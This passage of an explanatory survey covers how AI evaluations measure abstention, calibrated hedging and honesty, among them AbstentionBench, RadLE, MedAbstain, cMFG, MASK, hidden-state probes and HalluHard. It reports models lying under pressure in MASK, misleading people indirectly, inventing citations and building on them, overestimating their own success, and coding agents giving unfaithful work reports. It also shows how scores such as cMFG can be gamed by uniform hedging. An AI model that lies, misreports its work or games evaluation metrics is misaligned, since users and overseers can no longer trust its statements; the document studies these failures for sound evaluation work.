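Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.3 points from this and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Carbon is less accurate, but it more than makes up for that by declining to answer when it might be wrong, and the difference of about 2 points could matter in a close ranking. A model that declined every question would get 5 points.

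This formula also changes when a guess is worthwhile. A right guess raises accuracy, but it also removes a question from the base of the hallucination rate, so the model's existing errors weigh more. A wrong guess adds an error to the same base. If u is the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly and h is its hallucination rate, one more guess raises the contribution on average only when its chance of being right is above

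1 ÷ (1 + 2u − h)

The threshold is about 58% for Carbon and about 42% for a model with 20% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate. The same confidence in an answer can therefore justify giving it for one model but not for another. Under the net score, the threshold is 50% for every model.

The Index also includes HLE-Diamond, the shorter version of Humanity's Last Exam, with a weight of 10%. Models are prompted to give a confidence figure with each of the 1,000 answers, but the Index counts only whether the answer is right, so better calibration alone would not raise a model's Index score.

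### Questions that a model should not answer

AA-Omniscience has a right answer for every question, so a better-informed model has less reason to abstain. More knowledge doesn't help with a question that is faulty or incomplete. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. They cover five kinds of problem, illustrated here with invented examples:

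- The answer is unknown, as with the number of fish in the Atlantic at this moment.
- The question is underspecified, as when someone asks how long a drive will take without giving the destination.
- The question has a false premise, such as why the Moon is larger than the Earth.
- The answer is subjective, as with which composer wrote the most beautiful music.
- The model's information may be out of date, as when someone asks who won last week's election.

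The researchers use "abstention" to mean any refusal to answer definitively. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and lists a language model as the judge in AbstentionBench.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train reasoning models most directly.

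One plausible cause is that this training, like the training on GSM8K described earlier, rewards only right answers. But *AbstentionBench* compares models before and after training, and developers may change several things at once, so the result doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that large reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it by abstaining. If so, an evaluator who looks only at the final answer would underestimate how much the model recognizes about the problem. The user gets the same wrong answer either way, but a developer may find it easier to fix a model that already detects the difficulty.

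The finding about reasoning is from mid-2025 and may not describe current models. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA shows that two reasoning models can differ greatly in how often they abstain. Gemini 4 Carbon's result on AA-Omniscience, at a high reasoning setting, also shows that a model can reason extensively and still hold back from answering. But both benchmarks test missing knowledge. A model that has learned to decline obscure factual questions might still calculate a driving time when the question doesn't name the city. An evaluator would have to run current models on questions like those in AbstentionBench to find out.

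### Radiology cases with a confidence scale

In medicine, a model that recognises its limits can pass a case to a specialist. RadLE 2.0, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether models do this on 200 radiology cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) introduced the lab's first version in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In that version, radiologists were right in 83% of cases and the best model in about 30%, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

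The new version requires a diagnosis and a confidence level from 0 to 4, but allows "I don't know". At high confidence, a right answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number. "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 10 points per case, or 2,000 in total.

A panel of radiologists scored 988.7, or about 4.9 points per case. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, or about 3.8 per case. The panel got slightly less than half of the available points, so the cases are hard for radiologists too.

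A different model led on each of the lab's three measures. Claude Fable 5 led on the primary measure, a confidence-weighted score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, almost matching the human experts. Muse Spark 1.1 led on handover, which combines how reliable a model's own diagnoses are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. A hospital that wanted a model to sort routine cases from difficult ones might therefore prefer Muse Spark, even though Gemini is more accurate.

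Models with public weights and models built for medicine did much worse. They tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with considerable confidence. The lab concludes that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

The scoring rule gives less reason to report confidence honestly than it might seem. Suppose that at each level of confidence a right answer earns k points and a wrong answer loses k. A model with probability p of being right then expects

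pk − (1 − p)k = k(2p − 1)

If a model's chance of being right is above 50%, its expected score is highest at the top confidence level. If the chance is below 50%, "I don't know" is the best reply. A model that maximised its score would therefore never use the levels in between, even when it was only 60% sure. The score is still informative as long as developers don't train models to maximise it, because it penalises confident wrong answers. But for a model that always claims the highest confidence, it amounts to a net score (right answers minus wrong ones). Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a model that was 60% sure would do best by reporting 60%.

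### Medical questions with key facts removed

A radiologist can decline a case that is beyond their skill, but a doctor may also lack a fact that the patient hasn't mentioned yet. Machcha and colleagues built a benchmark, MedAbstain, to test whether models notice such gaps. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They then prepared four versions of each question:

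| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete question | Original | Original with the extra option |
| Key facts removed | Incomplete | Incomplete with the extra option |

GPT-4.1-mini identified and removed the facts needed to reach the answer. The researchers put the option to abstain at a random position among the others so that a preference for the last option couldn't affect the result.

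They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. In its simpler form, it works as follows:

1. For 30% of the questions, the evaluator subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct option from 1.
2. The evaluator finds the value q that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For every other question, the list includes each option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

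If the other questions resemble the first 30%, about 90% of the lists will contain the correct option. A longer list means the model is less certain. Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 20% to be listed. A model that gives four options 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% would list the first two, while a model that gives one option 95% would list only that one.

Longer lists generally went with lower accuracy and more frequent abstention, which suggests that length is a useful warning sign. Larger models did not consistently abstain better. Showing the model worked examples or telling it to reason step by step made little difference. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen models slightly raised accuracy and slightly lowered abstention, in line with what Kirichenko and colleagues found.

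People also judged some of the incomplete questions and considered abstaining appropriate for 77.55% of them. When the model abstained, they agreed 71.43% of the time (its precision), but it abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where they thought it should (its recall).

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. The low recall shows that it often fails to abstain, but the claim that it rarely abstains unnecessarily is doubtful. If a model abstained at random, on average 77.55% of its abstentions would be correct, because that share of the questions called for abstention. The reported precision is slightly below that.

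The sample also seems to have been small. All three percentages fit a set of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. If so, the model abstained on 5 of the 38 questions that called for it (13%) and 2 of the 11 that did not (18%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the model abstained more often where a doctor would have.

### Abstention that comes from the prompt

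MedAbstain's four versions allow a comparison between the effects of removing key facts about the patient and offering an option to abstain. Machcha and colleagues found that offering the option increased measured uncertainty much more than removing the facts did. If uncertainty about the patient governed the model's behaviour, removing the facts should have had the larger effect.

Part of this increase may come from the method, because an extra option adds one more possible entry to the list of plausible answers and takes some probability from the others. There were also exceptions, particularly GPT-4.1, which in some settings became more accurate when it could abstain. The largest increase came when the researchers both removed facts and offered the option to abstain, so the missing information had some effect. But removing facts that human judges mostly considered essential changed the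 models' uncertainty surprisingly little.

SimpleQA provides more direct evidence that wording matters. Kalai and colleagues' instruction to guess if unsure cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered from 63.2% to 1.5%. The model and questions were the same, so its knowledge can't have changed. Its abstentions under the usual prompt may still have reflected real uncertainty, since an unsure person would also guess when told to. But the abstention rate alone doesn't show how uncertain the model was.

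The same applies to AA-Omniscience, whose original prompt includes the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Giving every model this instruction makes the comparison fairer, but a model that responds strongly to such instructions will look more cautious than one that doesn't, even if both can tell equally well what they know. A company that uses such a model without the instruction may see more errors than the benchmark suggests.

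An evaluator can separate the two influences by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only whether the model has enough information. Suppose a model abstains on 30% of complete questions and 35% of the same questions with essential facts removed. The 35% alone would suggest that the model often detects missing information, but removing the facts raised its abstention rate by only 5 percentage points. A second model that abstains on 5% of the complete questions and 35% of the incomplete ones shows a 30-point increase, so it responds far more to missing information.

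## Do tests check that a model's wording matches its own confidence and belief?

An unsure model can abstain, or it can answer and say that it is unsure. Tests that ask for a percentage don't check whether the model's wording expresses its doubt. Chatbot users seldom ask for a number, so they judge how sure the model is by words such as "probably", or by their absence. A model whose percentages are well calibrated may still tell a user flatly that a treaty dates from 1874, and the user can't know that the model would have given that date only a 60% chance of being right.

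In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) devised a score for the mismatch between a model's wording and its confidence, and several later studies have adopted the score.

### Scoring the gap between wording and confidence

1. The evaluator divides a reply into claims. A reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961" contains two.
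2. A judge model rates how decisive each claim is, from 0 to 1. The rating estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, going only by the reply.
3. The evaluator asks the same question 20 more times. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of new answers that don't contradict it.
4. The score compares the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose the claim about politics has a decisiveness of 1 and no new answer contradicts it, so the gap is 0. The birth year has a decisiveness of 0.5, and 4 of the 20 new answers contradict it, so confidence is 0.8 and the gap is 0.3. The average gap is 0.15, so the reply scores 0.85, losing marks because it hedges too much on the birth year. The calculation doesn't use the correct year, so a model that consistently said 1962 without hedging would get full marks for that claim, whether or not it was right.

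A simple average of faithfulness over many replies would favor well-informed models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. To compare models, Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten confidence bins and gives each bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, however well-informed it is.

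*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. That holds for a model that always sounds certain, but other uninformative wording can score higher. If every claim has the same decisiveness d, the formula gives

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] ÷ 2

The score is 0.5 when d = 1 and 0.75 when d = 0.5. A model that put "maybe" in front of every answer could therefore score about 0.75 without helping a reader tell the answers it is confident in from its guesses. Yona and colleagues themselves warn in their 2026 paper that uniform hedging provides no signal. An evaluator who reports cMFG also needs to report whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

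### How faithful the wording is

The 2024 study tested three Gemini and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none expressed any uncertainty, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions, which contains real users' queries. Adding worked examples of good hedging brought Gemini Ultra's PopQA score back down to 0.53. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because models hedged some answers they gave consistently and did not hedge some answers they kept changing.

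*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best request for each model and dataset raised the averages to 0.50–0.62, and the exact wording of the request mattered little.

They also found that improving ordinary calibration can make wording less faithful. Fact-and-Reflection, which has a model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Temperature scaling, a statistical correction of the model's probabilities, had mixed effects but often helped.

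Liu and colleagues' remedy is an instruction that describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging words. They tested the description and the examples separately on PopQA, using instructions written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranges in the table cover the results from both models' instructions.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full instruction |
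|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The description of self-awareness helps every model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial, but the hedging examples alone account for about half of Gemini's gain and most of the gain for the other three. None of the scores exceeds the 0.75 that uniform hedging could earn, so we can't tell from cMFG alone how much of the improvement comes from hedging the right answers. Human annotators preferred the new replies to those from the simple request, with a win rate of 83%.

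The results also depend on the judge model. Liu and colleagues compared decisiveness ratings for 300 short answers with a survey of how people interpret hedging phrases. Ratings from the 2024 set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey, while Liu and colleagues' ratings reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exact scores from 2024 are therefore doubtful, although it is easy to tell when a model used no hedges at all.

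The same 2026 paper scores the individual steps of a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) applies the 2024 formula sentence by sentence. Newer models may do better than those in the table. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models, despite hallucinating more.

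A developer could also train a model to hedge faithfully, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does with a set of suitably hedged replies. Yona and colleagues say this is difficult because the right hedge depends on what the model knows at that point in its training, while the training examples are fixed. Training a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it knows well teaches it false doubt. To find out whether a model draws on its own uncertainty, they point to tests such as strategic games that reward a model for judging its own confidence well.

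### MASK and statements that contradict a belief

Faithful wording also requires that a model doesn't assert what it otherwise indicates is false. The main test of this is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI and describe in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private so that the team can check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

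Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three stages:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. For the poverty rate, it might cast the model as the spokesperson of a politician who wants to claim that poverty has almost disappeared.
2. In separate prompts, the evaluator asks the model about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions approach the fact indirectly. If the answers are inconsistent, the evaluator records that the model has no belief.
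3. A judge model works out which version of the proposition each reply asserts, and a program compares them. Vague replies such as "some people say" count as taking no position.

The comparison with the neutral answers measures honesty, and a separate comparison between those answers and the facts measures accuracy. For the poverty rate, the possible results include:

| Neutral answers | Reply under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
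|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Above 5% | Evasive | Accurate | Not a lie |
| Inconsistent | Either | No belief | Not a lie |

A model that is wrong about the poverty rate and repeats its error under pressure is still honest. In the fourth row, the model's statement happens to be true, but MASK counts it as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answers.

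MASK therefore tests only what a model does with facts it answers consistently. If a model gives a different birthday for Adam Kalai each time, it has no consistent belief to contradict, so a confidently invented date doesn't count as a lie. cMFG measures this problem by testing whether the model's wording reflects how consistent its answers are.

The team tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Claude scored 73.4%, but none of the leading models the team compared was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In at least 27% of cases, then, Claude must have evaded, refused or had no consistent belief.

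Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that scaling up models doesn't stop them from lying. MASK counts an answer as a lie only if the model's neutral answers are consistent, and larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, which may explain part of the decline.

The word "lie" also covers different situations. In some examples, the model misleads the person it is talking to. In others, the user asks the model to write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and it does. That user may know the text is false. Ren and colleagues reason that the text could deceive someone else, but the score mixes a model's honesty towards its user with its willingness to follow a bad instruction.

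### Later results and criticism of MASK

Several later studies use MASK to test ways of making models more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was honest in 53.6% of cases. Three methods of adjusting the network's internal signals while it wrote raised this to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that, for supplied facts, MASK tests whether the model contradicts the information in the prompt and doesn't use neutral questions.

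*Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK's public questions on 12 models that process images as well as text. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty. The researchers had expected honest models to do poorly as the impostor in a game where that player must deceive the others, but these two won about as often as average in that role. Because they tested only 12 models, the researchers make no claim about how well MASK predicts deception in the game. A high MASK score may show that a model seldom gives in to this kind of pressure, without showing that it would be bad at deceiving when a game requires it.

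A more serious criticism is that MASK's labels may be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a test in which a second model read each full conversation, including the background instructions, and judged whether the tested model had lied. Its verdicts often differed from MASK's, and it frequently found lies in conversations that MASK labels honest. When the researchers read such cases, they often agreed with the second model. For example, one MASK proposition is that a church's staff know about rodents in the building. A reply could mislead people about the rodents without denying that the staff know about them.

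The same paper accepts that this matters less for MASK's original purpose, which is to compare how often different models lie. That defence works if the labels are wrong about equally often for every model, but a model that deceives indirectly would still look better than one that makes plain false statements. In Ren and colleagues' own check of 150 examples, human labels led to the same verdict as the automatic process 86.4% of the time. They assessed the process as they had designed it, so the result doesn't show whether each proposition captures the deception that matters.

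### Answers that a model encodes but doesn't give

Repeated samples and neutral questions both rely on what a model writes. Some researchers instead look at its hidden states, the numbers the network computes while processing text. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inside-Out* whether hidden states contain more factual knowledge than the model's outputs show.

One study measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and counting how often a score ranked the correct answer higher. Some scores came from the model's outputs, such as the probability of writing an answer or P(True), in which the model judges an answer it has been shown. For comparison, another score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on questions about other facts to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct.

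The question of which company makes the Volvo B58 shows the difference. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, and tested Gemma 2 9B on the eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. Gemma had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

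The study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

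Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in earlier studies, which classified statements one at a time, could have detected only the model's uncertainty about its wrong answers. They argue that ranking the correct answer above all the alternatives to the same question is much better evidence that the model encodes the fact.

This also limits what repeated sampling can reveal. If an evaluator asked Gemma 20 times about the B58, Gemma would mostly answer "BMW". The evaluator would then record fairly high confidence and count a fairly firm assertion as faithful. But the probe gave "BMW" a 2% chance of being correct, so an evaluator using the probe would count the same assertion as badly overconfident.

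### A circuit for answering or abstaining

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that a model can register internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined how this happens in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable questions, questions with no definitive answer, and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information.

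The researchers took the highest score a model gave to any first token that begins an answer, then subtracted the highest score it gave to any first token that begins an expression such as "I don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The model had some information about which questions were unanswerable, but that information did not influence its decisions enough.

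To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They trained the gates to push the model towards answering the answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They then continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once to close them. The components whose gates resisted this pressure were the ones that mattered, a median of 5.2% of the total. Components that favour answering tended to come early, while those that favour abstaining came late and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

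Some of the results don't fit that account neatly. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. They propose that these components also help the model distinguish the two kinds of question. Strengthening the components that favour abstaining didn't improve that distinction. Moderate strengthening cut the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

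Reading the circuit's signals worked better than strengthening the circuit. A small classifier that used these signals made the right decision in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier did no better than the margin when it used randomly chosen components, so the circuit carries useful information. An existing detector that reads the network's full internal state reached 79%, so the circuit isn't the only source of such information.

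These results concern questions that the model could not answer properly, either because no one has enough information or because the supplied text doesn't provide it. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai's birthday is.

### What internal evidence could add to a benchmark

On an ordinary benchmark, a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the fact, encodes it but can't produce it, or detects that the question is unanswerable and guesses anyway. Internal evidence could help separate these cases, which call for different fixes. For example, more training data might supply a missing fact, while a better way of generating answers might recover one the model already encodes. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct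 answer had always been among the candidates.

HELM, Humanity's Last Exam and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index all score models by their outputs. The main obstacle to testing hidden states as well is probably that outside evaluators can't read them in most commercial models. Hidden states also differ between models, so an evaluator has to train a new probe for each one, and a low score could mean that the probe is poor. Yona and colleagues add that probes for truth often fail on material unlike their training data. The work required is another obstacle. Gekhman and colleagues limited their study to small models because they sampled and labelled 1,000 answers per question.

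A suite could still report internal measurements for models with public weights in a separate table. It couldn't fairly combine those measurements with the scores of models it can only test from outside.

### Do these methods reveal a belief?

Critics can object that an evaluator who repeats or rephrases a question only gets more text. A model might give the same answer 20 times because of a learned pattern, and its reply to a neutral question depends on the prompt as much as its reply under pressure does. Keeling and Street doubt whether current techniques track a model's credences, and that doubt applies here too.

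Yona and colleagues avoid part of the objection by defining confidence in terms of behaviour. "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one. A user can act on that information whatever the model believes. They accept that some consistent answers will be wrong and call these "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. The Volvo example is a problem for this reply, because Gemma appears to encode the knowledge already. However, the formula from Yona, Aharoni and Geva allows other measures of confidence, including internal ones.

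The results depend on how confidence is measured. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that other estimates of confidence agreed poorly with the models' wording, so they used repeated sampling for the main results. Choosing a measure partly because it agrees with the wording could make the wording seem to match the models' confidence better than it does.

Ren and colleagues concede that the question of belief is open and, for MASK, define belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. To support this definition, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role after each test and asked whether its earlier reply had been truthful. Excluding evasive cases, its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. But this follow-up is itself another prompt, and GPT-4o could have answered it by comparing the earlier reply with its usual answer, without any record of having meant to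 deceive. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the model contradicted itself than that it lied. Either way, the contradiction harms someone who relied on the false statement, because the same model would have answered a neutral question differently.

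## What is measured in long answers, conversations and agent tasks?

Most of the tests described so far ask for one short answer, which an evaluator can mark right or wrong and compare with one confidence figure. This doesn't work for a long answer, which usually mixes sound and doubtful claims. Suppose a reply makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. On average 19 will be right, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Both percentages are accurate, but neither would help a reader find any wrong claims.

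In conversations and agent tasks, errors can also carry forward. A chatbot that invents a court case in its first reply may build on it in its third, and an agent that misreads a file may base the rest of its work on the mistake. An evaluator who scores every step separately would miss that the later errors came from the first.

### How HalluHard checks long answers

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation and adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. In the first three fields, grading works as follows:

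1. A language model extracts the individual claims that have a citation.
2. The grading system searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and reads sources in full where necessary, including PDFs.
3. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists and matches the details in the citation.
4. It then decides whether the source supports the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Programming replies seldom cite sources, so the judge reads the whole reply and counts it as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, installation command or function.

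To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per reply. The table gives the hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
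| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The programming figure is a share of replies, but the other figures in the average are shares of claims. If a reply made five claims, each with an independent 30% chance of failing, it would have an 83% chance of containing at least one failure. A rate of about 30% is therefore much worse in law than in programming.

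Web search helped models find real sources more than it helped them report what the sources contain. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of failed references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of its claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, which may be why its rate of unsupported claims fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

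In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. On research questions, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model, which suggests that models were building on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task from building a whole program to fixing one function.

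### What hedging and abstaining earn

HalluHard gives no credit for hedging or abstaining. The prompt for extracting legal claims includes an instruction to skip hedging and expressions of uncertainty, and the prompts for research and medicine are similar. If an abstention reaches the judge anyway, it doesn't count as a hallucination.

A model can still lower its error rate by abstaining. Suppose a reply would contain ten claims, four of them wrong, which is an error rate of 40%. If the model replaced three of the wrong claims with "I couldn't confirm this", one of the remaining seven would be wrong, and the rate would drop to 14%. The rate would also be 14% if the model left out the three claims without comment, but the reader wouldn't know that anything was missing.

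A wrong claim that begins with "I think" might also escape a penalty. The extractor could drop it, or the judge could treat it as an abstention, because the judge's definition of abstention includes expressing uncertainty about what a source contains.

Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per reply keeps the comparison fair to models that write more, but this only partly solves the problem. A model that makes five safe claims could score 0%, the best possible score. Adding 15 riskier claims to those five would probably worsen the score, even if most of the additions were right and useful.

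Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure works of art and research papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items than on the obscure ones, where they tended to guess. The researchers suggest that a model has seen enough about an obscure paper in training to attempt an answer, but not enough to get it right.

Models abstained much more often on these short questions than in long answers, so a high abstention rate on a test like SimpleQA doesn't show that a model will admit ignorance when it writes several paragraphs. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduces abstention may therefore not apply to every model family.

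### Credit for uncertainty in a rubric

An evaluator can reward appropriate doubt in a long answer by scoring it against a rubric, a list of things a good reply should or should not contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, and responding under uncertainty is one of its seven themes. Physicians wrote the criteria, each worth positive or negative points, and a language model checks which ones a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

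Suppose a user asks whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a certain medicine, and little research exists. A rubric might give 8 points for explaining that the evidence is limited and 5 for suggesting a pharmacist, and subtract 6 for a flat assurance that the combination is safe. A reply that did only the first two would earn the full 13 points. One that suggested a pharmacist but also gave the flat assurance would earn −1.

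This makes uncertainty part of the score, but it mainly measures whether a reply reflects what doctors know. The same rubric applies to every model, so a model can earn the 8 points because it has learned that evidence on the supplement is limited. The rubric would not show whether the model can tell which of its own medical claims are likely to be wrong. An evaluator would have to measure the model's confidence separately, for instance by repeating the question.

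### Errors by the grader

Both benchmarks depend on a language model's judgment. To check the model's judgment in their benchmark, Fan and colleagues had two people grade more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The grading took about ten hours.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 93.5% | 92.5% |
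| HalluHard's judge and the people's consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An older method that reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Some disagreements between the judge and human graders arose because one was stricter than the other. The judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, while a human grader accepted it. A claim fails if its reference fails, so this page error counts as much as an invented study. In another case, the judge accepted a claim about a trademark ruling, but a human grader found that the claim went beyond what the court had written.

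A judge's errors can shrink the measured gap between models even when the error rate is the same in both directions. Suppose a judge marks 12% of sound claims as hallucinations and misses 12% of the real ones. A model with a true hallucination rate of 30% would get a measured rate of about 35% (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12), and a model with a true rate of 60% would get about 58%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 23. The ranking would stay the same here, but a smaller real difference could be lost in random variation, or reverse if the judge was harsher on one model's style.

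A grader can also mistake an agent's confident report for finished work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that language models acting as judges can rely on surface signals such as confident closing language. To avoid this, an evaluator has to compare the agent's report with a record of what the agent did.

### Predicting success before a task

An agent that could predict its failures could decline tasks it was likely to fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence fell steadily in more capable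 Claude models, but not in the other two families.

The researchers then offered each model nine paid contracts in a row. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so a contract was worth accepting if the model had more than a 50% chance of solving it. They chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt, the model learned the result.

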